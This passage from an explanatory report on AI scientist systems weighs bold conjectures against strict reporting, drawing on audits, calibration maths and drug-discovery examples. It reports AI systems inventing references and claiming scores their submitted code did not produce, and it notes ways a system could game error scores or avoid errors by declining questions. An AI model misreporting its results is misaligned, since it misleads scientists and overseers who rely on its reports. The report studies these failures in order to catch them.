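| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

A system can avoid one of these faults and still have another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were genuine, but it invented a fifth of its references. The AI Scientist v2 invented no references but reported seven wrong scores, four of which were taken from a different version of the program. In one case the submitted program scored 22.79 and the paper claimed 25.39. Some of the other failures were less serious, such as programs that crashed outside their original setup. Meng and colleagues had to adapt The AI Scientist v2 heavily to these problems, and they advise against comparing its figure in the last column with the others.

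### Made-up data in place of measurements

In biology, generated data can create an effect that the experiment never showed. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, describes an analysis by the computational biologist Thomas Burger that distinguishes two uses of a model's output. A drug candidate that a model suggests still has to work in an experiment. But if a model fills gaps in the measurements, its errors become part of the evidence.

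Suppose the research assistant measures scar tissue in six dishes treated with the blood-pressure drug, and three of the readings fail. The other three average 100, the same as the untreated dishes. A model that learned from successful drugs fills in each missing reading as 60. The treated dishes now average 80, so the drug appears to reduce scarring by 20 percent. Burger thinks subtler changes are a more common danger, because a model that cleans up raw signals can strengthen or weaken them without the scientist noticing.

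Burger told Öz that "it is possible to have hallucinations that lead to genuine discoveries." He compared them to lucky laboratory accidents, which need the same confirmation as any other finding. The comparison supports testing a strange output, but not using it as data.

### Invented references

Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count, and they have spread well beyond AI scientist systems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references match no database because of errors such as a garbled title, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references in papers written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent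 in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. They estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published a separate count in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering invented references in biomedical papers. Topaz told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) that the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out at roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times the higher of those figures. The methods probably explain much of the gap, since Topaz's team tried to confirm individual fabrications and excluded typing errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. Both counts rise steeply, but the actual rate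 remains uncertain.

Conferences show the same trend. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

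An AI scientist system can avoid most of this by citing only papers it has retrieved. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, ScientistOne and The AI Scientist v2 took every reference from a database and invented none, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory. Citing only retrieved papers doesn't restrict which ideas a system can propose. The assistant can still suggest the blood-pressure drug, but it can't cite the 2019 binding study because no database contains it.

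### Kosmos is least accurate when it interprets

A real citation or a correctly copied number can still support a wrong conclusion. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset, alternating between analysis and literature search. Every statement in its reports cites either code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists had to find support for the statements themselves, without seeing the code or papers behind them.

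| Type of statement | Accurate | Number, worked out from the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining sources | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretation scored much lower than the other two. It had only 19 statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The developers chose the three reports themselves and call them representative.

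In one study, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went beyond its data. It analysed the brain chemistry of cooled mice and correctly found that levels of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed. It then ruled out the possibility that the mice were making more of them from scratch. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making it, so it couldn't show whether production had increased.

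Newer systems have lower reported error rates, but on different measures. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 3.6 to 16.7 percent of their system's accepted claims either didn't match their sources, code or experiments or couldn't be verified. Three competing systems did worse in every comparison, mostly because they made more unverifiable claims. These figures aren't comparable with Kosmos's 79.4 percent, because a claim can match its evidence and still be wrong.

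### How AutoResearch separates ideas from conclusions

AutoResearch, from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, has strict rules for accepting results and looser ones for proposing ideas. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes the process:

1. Three language models look for a mechanism that works in one field and might solve a problem in another. They can also answer that nothing carries over.
2. Three reviewers assess each proposal, which needs at least two votes to advance.
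3. The system checks the surviving ideas against recent research and turns each into a plan for an experiment.
4. Agents write the code and run the experiment. The system stores every action with its output and the file that recorded it.
5. A separate evaluator receives the hypothesis, the plan, the criteria and the files, but not the reasoning of the agents that produced the result. It answers pass, partial or fail.
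6. Anything short of a pass goes back for diagnosis, revision or another run. Only claims that pass become conclusions.

In one week the system generated about 2,584 ideas. About 355 entered the queue for experiments, about 22 were tested, and about 14 held up. A system can reasonably make that many guesses if it reports almost none of them as findings. The 14 successes don't show whether the more than 300 queued ideas that were never tested would have held up.

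EvoMap audited AutoResearch and four other systems on two tasks and counted the confirmed problems in each one's work:

| System | Matching images to text | Multiplying matrices |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 5 | 4 |
| R&D-Agent | 11 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 7 |
| Agent Laboratory | 18 | 5 |
| The AI Scientist | 27 | 8 |

On the first task, AutoResearch also improved the retrieval score from 32.84 to 34.69, so the checks didn't stop it from making progress. Its lead on the second task is too small to mean much. The developers counted the problems themselves, on two tasks, and the counts don't account for how serious each problem was or how many claims each system made. An outside audit would be much stronger evidence.

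ScientistOne's results are also some evidence that careful reporting is compatible with good search. Among the five systems that Meng and colleagues audited, it found the best solution to two of the five problems, tied for the best on another, and trailed on the other two.

### Linking each claim to its source

A claim record links every statement in a report to the run, file or paper behind it. The simplest automatic check, which only looks for a reported number somewhere in the system's files, isn't enough. *Beyond fabrication* reports that this check accepts 87 to 95 percent of misattributed numbers, because those numbers do appear in the files.

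A better check compares the context as well. For each number, a program collects the words around it in the paper (C) and the words attached to a matching value in a result file (E), then calculates

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together. If the paper's sentence has six relevant words, the file entry has five and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ (√8 × √6), or 0.43. The program then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the score reaches 0.12 and the real number beats all the altered ones.

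Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. A developer who treated uncertified claims as false would throw out many sound results. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

ScientistOne first drafts a plain summary, tagging each factual claim with a pointer to a log line, score file or reference. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the scores match, and a model checks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system then turns the corrected summary into a paper and checks the claims again. Of 639 numerical claims in its 15 papers, 98.1 percent matched their log lines to within 5 percent. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" was harder to catch because it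 has no number to compare.

### Fixing predictions before the test

A claim record can show where a result came from, but not whether the system planned to test for it in advance. Suppose the blood-pressure drug has no effect on scarring, and the assistant measures 20 independent signs of scarring, each with a 5 percent chance of looking improved by accident. The chance that at least one looks improved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the assistant names one sign beforehand as its test, the chance of a false positive is 5 percent. The other 19 can still suggest new conjectures, which the assistant should label as conjectures.

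AutoResearch sets such criteria before it runs an experiment. For the matrix task, a program had to finish within 200 milliseconds, keep its numerical error below a tiny threshold and vary by less than 20 percent over ten runs. The first attempt was fast and accurate but varied too much between runs. The system traced the problem to its timer, which had added up the time used by several processors instead of measuring elapsed time. After the correction, the program took a steady 3.4 milliseconds.

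AutoResearch also uses targets to decide when to stop. On a task of recognising tweets about disasters, its score rose from 0.763 to 0.805 but levelled off below the target of 0.835, so it ended the work and kept the negative result. Without a target, a report could have presented the improvement as a success.

Advance predictions work only if the system can't rewrite them later, so the record needs a date and some protection against editing. An agent that notices an unexpected pattern can still report it as an observation, then write down a prediction and test it on new data.

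### A separate agent that repeats the analysis

An agent is poorly suited to check its own results because it starts from the same assumptions. AutoResearch therefore withholds the earlier reasoning from its evaluator. The evaluator can still miss the same errors as the first agent if both run on the same model, and like any checker, it can pass results that should fail.

The second agent judges research more accurately when it receives the logs and code along with the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of fault in AI-written research. It was right 51 percent of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault.

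It can be hard to tell whether an auditor's complaint is a false alarm. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an auditor that checked scientific code against written instructions. It complained about some code that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these complaints identified real differences between the code and the instructions, while others came from contradictions within the instructions. Rerunning an analysis is often more decisive than reading it. Meng and colleagues found the AI Scientist v2's wrong scores by running the submitted programs and comparing the results with the papers.

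### Giving each claim a probability

Pass or fail is a crude label for an idea with a 20 percent chance of being true. A system could state the probability instead, and developers could score it once the truth is known. The usual score is the squared error, (q − c)², the penalty in the training reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, with q as the stated probability and c as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the claim's real chance of being true is p, the expected error is

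p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the claim's own uncertainty, and the second from misstating that uncertainty. If a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, reporting 20 percent gives an expected error of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 90 percent gives 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65.

| Real chance | Stated chance | Expected squared error |
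|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.77 |

The score therefore penalizes a bold idea only slightly when the system states its uncertainty accurately. On average, a 5 percent guess adds no more error than a 95 percent claim. But the score doesn't measure whether an idea is worth having, so a system could lower its average error by adding hundreds of silly ideas at 1 percent each.

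Nobody knows the probability p that a single conjecture is true, so developers have to check stated probabilities in groups. If a system gives each of 100 claims a 20 percent chance of being true and only five turn out true, it is overconfident. This check requires many tested claims, and a laboratory that tests only the most promising ones will get a biased estimate of how accurate the system's probabilities are.

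Even rough probabilities would help. The scientists found 58 percent of Kosmos's interpretations accurate, so stating them all as certain would give an expected squared error of 0.42 per statement. Marking each as 58 percent likely would reduce that to 0.24 without changing the interpretations.

Other fields already report uncertainty this way. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes CovidSim, a simulation that influenced Britain's response to COVID-19. When researchers ran it thousands of times with different plausible inputs, the average death toll in one scenario was almost double that of the single run in an influential report. Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling have proposed a way to estimate similar uncertainty in neural networks, but they have not yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

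### Lost labels and tired readers

All these labels can disappear when somebody copies or shortens the text. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and more than ten preprints that contain placeholder numbers, blanks or notes such as "TBD". One preprint's abstract states that its method proved 100 percent of the problems in one set and 90.6 percent in another. The table with those numbers has the caption "Planning scenario, not measured results," but the abstract, which is the part most people read, omits this warning. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

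Systems sometimes remove labels by design. ScientistOne deletes its evidence tags from the finished paper, presumably to make it readable, so a reader who has only the paper can't trace a number to its log. Keeping the record in a separate file distributed with the paper would avoid cluttering the text, but it wouldn't help once someone quotes a single sentence elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references get past arXiv's moderators. Of those they traced from bioRxiv preprints to journals, 85.3 percent remained in the published version. Some now appear in several papers' reference lists, so a search engine may return an entry for a paper that doesn't exist. If the assistant's 2019 binding study spread this way, a reader who looked it up might conclude that it was real.

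The evidence that readers tire of checking is weaker. Topaz, who studies medical AI and knew about hallucinations, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference. After several rounds of revision, a journal editor still found a reference the chatbot had invented. In Topaz's survey, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. These cases show that checking can fail, but not whether the cause is fatigue, lack of time or misplaced trust.

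A program can look up every reference before a paper goes out, and Topaz wants journals to do this before peer review. It is much harder to automate checking whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it, or whether an interpretation follows from the data. Readers who can check only a few statements would do best to start with the interpretations, where Kosmos was wrong about four times in ten.

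## How developers can set the balance

Developers can set the level of boldness separately for an AI scientist system's prompts, search, tests and report. How boldly the system should propose ideas depends mostly on the time and money needed to check them. Its reporting should be stricter the more harm a wrong result could do.

### One setting for the whole system

The simplest policy treats accuracy and creativity as shares of a fixed budget. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write this as

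A + α × C = κ

where A is accuracy, C is creativity, κ is the model's total capacity and α is a weight. With κ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model with a creativity of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.8. Raising its creativity to 0.6 would lower its accuracy to 0.7. Mohsin and colleagues recommend a low α for medicine and law and a high one for fiction and brainstorming. In practice, this means a low temperature and retrieved documents for factual work, and a higher temperature with looser requirements for creative work.

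The paper assumes this equation without deriving it and uses α for two different things. In the equation, α is the accuracy a model loses per unit of creativity, which depends on the model, but in the recommendation it is how much a task needs creativity, which depends on the user.

The trade-off between reliability and originality doesn't seem to be fixed. Banerjee and colleagues tested two methods for reducing hallucination and found that one raised originality while the other lowered it. *CREATE* found that GPT-5 produced more factually correct links than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored lower on creative usefulness. But when only fully factual chains counted, open-weight models fell far behind Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so some models can offer more of both reliability and originality than others.

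Mohsin and colleagues also conclude that no one configuration suits every task, which is true even if the equation is wrong. An AI scientist system performs several tasks, so this is a reason to change the setting between them. A single setting still makes sense when a model answers once and nobody checks the answer.

### Bold proposals and strict reports

Ross King, who helped create the robot scientists Adam and Eve, recommends separating the step that generates ideas from the step that accepts them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a design in which generators produce varied candidates, then independent modules look for the nearest earlier work, derive predictions and reject any candidate that no experiment could distinguish from its rivals. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) proposes a similar loop for noticing that two fields are studying the same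 mathematical object. The system abstains if a match fails verification. Farmer developed the idea from a single documented case and proposes a benchmark to test it.

A small experiment gives this policy mixed support. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, combined a generator at temperature 1 with a critic at 0.5 and an evaluator at 0.2. The system worked on two problems, removing salt from seawater and breaking a parliamentary deadlock. On average, 44 percent of its ideas counted as valid and highly novel, compared with 14 percent from a single prompt. But when a model reviewed and revised its own ideas, the figure was 66 percent.

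A language model judged whether the ideas were feasible, and they counted as "novel" just for being worded differently from the simpler methods' ideas. No version gave all the agents the same temperature, so the experiment can't show whether different temperatures helped.

Strict reporting also becomes harder as a system makes progress. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a system generates ideas, keeps those that pass a check and retrains on them. Once it has found the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and a checker that was good enough before may start to let in mostly errors. To keep the share of wrong ideas among new passes below a limit L, the checker can pass at most this share of all wrong ideas:

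f = t × m × L ÷ (u × (1 − L))

Here m is the share of proposals that are both true and new, u is the share that are wrong, and t is the share of true new ideas that pass. Suppose L is 10 percent and t is 90 percent. If 1 percent of proposals are true and new and the rest are wrong, the checker can pass about one in every 1,000 wrong ideas. If only 0.1 percent are true and new, it can pass about one in every 10,000. Retraining on a wrong idea that passed may also lead the model to generate more like it.

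When a checker can't meet this standard, a system can make a weaker claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only what the evidence supports. If a drug candidate works in cells, for example, the system can report that laboratory tests support it under those conditions. The research assistant could say that the blood-pressure drug reduced scarring in a tissue model, without calling it a treatment.

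Checks also have to start well before the final report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends verifying every stage and taking results from the raw data because models tend to mistake errors for signal.

### Agents with different degrees of boldness

Developers can also divide the work among cautious and bold agents, much as a scientific community does. The organisation theorist James March argued in 1991 that organisations tend to favour exploitation (refining what already works) over exploration, because exploitation brings quicker and more certain rewards. This can leave them stuck with a mediocre approach.

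The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied how a community should divide its researchers among competing approaches. Suppose ten agents working on approach A would have a 65 percent chance of success. With five agents on each approach, A would have a 60 percent chance and B a 30 percent chance. If the outcomes are independent, splitting the group raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds to 72 percent, even though B is less likely to succeed than A. Kitcher showed that, under certain assumptions, scientists who act in their own interest can reach the best division. AI agents don't usually compete for prizes, so a developer has to assign them to approaches.

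Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring an unknown landscape. Each position is a research approach, and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. The simulation compared three kinds of scientist:

- Controls ignore one another. They take a step and continue if the ground rises. If it falls, they step back and turn in a random direction. On level ground they usually stay put, but have a 2 percent chance of moving in a random direction.
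- Followers prefer approaches that others have already taken.
- Mavericks avoid approaches that others have already taken.

All-maverick groups did far better than controls, and all-follower groups did worse. Mavericks also helped followers discover more in mixed groups, which Weisberg and Muldoon considered ideal for many fields.

Later work weakened these conclusions. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors in the reasoning behind them and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the success of all-maverick groups to implausible modelling choices. Dividing labour did help in her own model, but only under some conditions. In *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto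 (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists followed could change those results substantially.

Developers therefore can't use the simulations to decide what proportion of agents should be mavericks. The simulations also use different definitions of a maverick. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), the maverick ignores the consensus and picks at random from all possible models, without trying to avoid earlier work.

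Developers of AI systems have begun to use similar ideas. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt that has agents start work without knowing the favoured hypothesis. They share ideas only after recording their own findings, and when agents converge, a lead agent redirects them to neglected mechanisms. Other agents look for leaked data, faulty controls and exaggerated conclusions. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents without a central coordinator kept finding improvements after single agents had stopped, but boldness may not be the only reason, since a team differs from a single agent in other ways too.

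Agents with different roles, or even different models, may not produce very different ideas, so King recommends also giving them different data, starting assumptions and search methods.

### An accurate model with a bold search

Another policy keeps the model accurate throughout and lets a search program decide when to try something uncertain. The drug-discovery robot Eve worked on this principle before modern language models existed. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe its procedure:

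1. Eve tests a random part of its library of chemical compounds.
2. It repeats the tests on apparent successes, at several doses.
3. It fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. It selects a batch of compounds that combine high predicted activity with high uncertainty.
5. It adds the new results to its data and repeats the last two steps.

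Eve could choose from an existing library, but a language model has to write its own ideas, and a search can't select an idea that the model never writes. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system can't discover anything outside its initial range unless something widens that range. Retraining on accepted ideas can also narrow the range in practice. In one version of their model, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an accepted idea over an undiscovered one by e^η. With η = 0.1, those odds grow about 150-fold after 50 rounds. Pulling each update back toward a fixed original model limits this effect but doesn't add new ideas.

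Developers who adopt this policy can widen the range of ideas a system generates by varying the prompts, adding a second model or including suggestions from an expert. Avestimehr and colleagues show that human guidance can help a system generate ideas it couldn't generate alone, though their theory treats discoveries as separate items and doesn't cover new concepts or measurements.

Developers can combine these policies. A reasonable default is to have an accurate model propose varied, clearly labelled conjectures, let the search favour some uncertain ones, and apply strict rules to the system's final report. This recommendation is inferred from separate studies rather than from a direct comparison.

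### When a bold setting is worthwhile

A developer can compare a cautious and a bold setting by estimating what their discoveries are worth. In the earlier example, 10,000 cautious proposals produced 585 passes, 90 of them true, while 10,000 bold ones produced 517 passes, 18 of them true. Let an ordinary discovery be worth 1, and suppose that following up each pass costs 0.1. If each discovery at the bold setting is worth v, the net values are

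cautious = 90 − 0.1 × 585 = 31.5

bold = 18v − 0.1 × 517 = 18v − 51.7

These are equal when v is about 4.6. The bold setting wins only if its discoveries are worth more than that on average.

Cheaper follow-up on its own favours the cautious setting. If follow-up were free, the break-even value would rise to 5, because the cautious setting has more passes to follow up and so saves more. The cost of follow-up matters more for deciding whether to do the research at all. At 0.2 per pass, the cautious setting would lose 27, and the bold one would need discoveries worth at least 5.7 each to cover its costs.

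First checks that use fewer resources can make a much larger difference because they let a system test a greater number of bold proposals. The table compares the same 10,000 cautious proposals with different numbers of bold ones. It assumes that further proposals from the cautious setting would only repeat earlier ones.

| Bold proposals | Wrong ideas that pass | Cost of each extra first check | Break-even value of v |
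|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | None needed | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | None needed | 4.6 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 1.4 |

A more accurate checker doesn't change the break-even value if both settings get 10,000 proposals. But combining it with first checks that use few resources nearly removes the bold setting's disadvantage. The bold setting can then find as many true ideas as the cautious one by making five times as many proposals.

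A portfolio, which splits the budget between the settings, can also help when cautious ideas start to repeat. Suppose the first 8,000 cautious proposals lead to 78 discoveries and the last 2,000 to only 12. Those last 2,000 have a net value of about 0.9 after subtracting the cost of following up 111 passes. Replacing them with 2,000 bold proposals would give 3.6 discoveries on average, at a follow-up cost of about 10.3. This replacement is worthwhile if v is above 3.1, whereas switching completely to bold proposals would require v to be above 4.6.

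If every cautious proposal were equally productive, a portfolio would never have a higher expected value than the better of the two settings. A portfolio could still help a laboratory that doesn't know v, because a small share of bold proposals would provide some evidence about it. King recommends keeping both kinds of work because a radical hypothesis may be unlikely but have transformative consequences.

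### Three systems, three sets of choices

The table applies these principles to three kinds of system. Recommendations marked "Inferred" are based on the break-even rule or on results from other tasks, and have not been tested directly in such a system.

| | Mathematics with a proof checker | Drug discovery with costly assays | Literature assistant with untested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ask for many different methods, from several models (inferred) | Start from different research fields and ask for a mechanism and a test (inferred) | Answer from retrieved papers, with conjectures only on request (inferred) |
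| Search | Strongly favour rarely tried approaches (inferred) | Combine predicted activity with uncertainty, and begin with about 20% of the budget for unlikely ideas (share inferred) | Look for contrary evidence as well as support |
| Testing budget | Check every formal proof, and stop when new results cost more than they are worth (inferred) | Screen cheaply, repeat successes, then use a different kind of assay | Check whether each source supports the exact claim |
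| Reporting | Call a result proved only after the checker accepts it and an expert confirms the statement | State which test the drug passed and under what conditions | Separate reported findings, interpretations and conjectures |
| Main measure | Cost per new and useful theorem (inferred) | Confirmed discoveries per dollar, separately for cautious and bold ideas (inferred) | Share of claims that their sources support |

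For the mathematics system, the break-even value can be close to 1, because proof checking takes few resources and almost never passes a wrong proof. The developer should count distinct theorems instead of accepted proofs, because a system could otherwise raise its score by proving 20 trivial variations of one result. The cost should include experts' time. If a computer can't check the system's proofs, experts have to, and their time becomes the main expense. The drug-discovery settings are then a better guide.

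A laboratory testing drugs can use the economic model that Williams and colleagues built for Eve. The model takes the money saved by not testing some compounds and subtracts the value of missed successes and the cost of each new round of selection. Williams and colleagues replayed stored results for 14,400 compounds and found that, for one malaria target, the best choice was to test between a third and a half of them. Selective testing saved the most when compounds were valuable and rounds were quick.

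This model doesn't determine how much of the budget should go to unlikely ideas. The 20 percent in the table comes from the invented portfolio above, and a laboratory should adjust it as results arrive. The laboratory can also estimate its rate of false passes by mixing in compounds it knows are inactive. Ding and colleagues distinguish ideas that judges consider new from ideas that turn out to be new and true, and a laboratory should count only the second kind as successes.

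Eve's work on malaria shows why a different kind of assay is useful. Tests in engineered yeast suggested that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Williams and colleagues then tested the enzyme directly and found that it was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human version. Because the two tests agree, the yeast result is less likely to be an artifact of the method. Together they support the claim that TNP-470 blocks the enzyme, but they don't show that it cures malaria.

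The break-even rule fails for a literature assistant whose answers nobody tests, because every answer effectively passes, true or false. Training on more scientific text isn't enough to prevent false answers. Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million papers and other scientific materials, still generated fake references, and its developers withdrew the public demo soon after release.

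King recommends that such an assistant distinguish results that independent teams have reproduced from those of a single laboratory, and avoid counting several papers on the same data as separate evidence. If it finds no paper linking the blood-pressure drug to the protein, it should say so rather than claim that no link exists. Experts can check a random sample of its claims against the sources. The developer should also record how often the assistant declines to answer, since it could avoid errors by answering almost no questions.

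### Harm and the choice of setting

The more harm a claim would do if it were wrong, the more evidence the system should have before reporting it as established. The confidence thresholds described earlier for grading answers can be used here too. If a wrong finding does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a claim should be more than 90 percent likely to be true. A claim below the threshold can still appear as a conjecture if readers will treat it as one. But when the test itself could hurt someone, as when a doctor gives a patient an unproven drug, the system also has to be stricter about which ideas it recommends for testing.

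*Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes a strict system for psychiatry that combines brain scans with health records to suggest explanations and possible treatments for individual patients. One agent searches the literature and classifies each hypothesis as reliable, unreliable or insufficiently supported. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again and re-evaluates the hypothesis, making at most three attempts. Only supported hypotheses reach the next stage. An unusual idea with no published evidence, such as the link between the blood-pressure drug and the protein, would probably never get through. This filter is reasonable for decisions about a patient, but it would serve a laboratory looking for new treatments poorly.

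The developer, the laboratory and the user should control different settings, though this too is an inference. Developers are best placed to enforce minimum reporting standards, such as real citations, accurate labels and claim records, because users can't easily tell when these are missing. A laboratory should choose how much to spend on unlikely ideas, since it pays for the assays and can estimate what a discovery would be worth. Users can choose how many conjectures to read, but shouldn't be able to make the system present them as findings.

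When a mistake would harm other people, the person who hopes to make the discovery shouldn't set the threshold alone. For example, a hospital's ethics committee or a regulator can represent patients. King likewise argues that an AI system can estimate how much answering a question would reduce scientific uncertainty, but can't decide on its own which human needs deserve priority.

A laboratory also needs controls it can use. Some companies no longer let customers change the temperature, so developers could instead offer settings for how many different starting points to use, what share of the budget to spend on unlikely ideas, and what evidence a claim needs before it enters the report.
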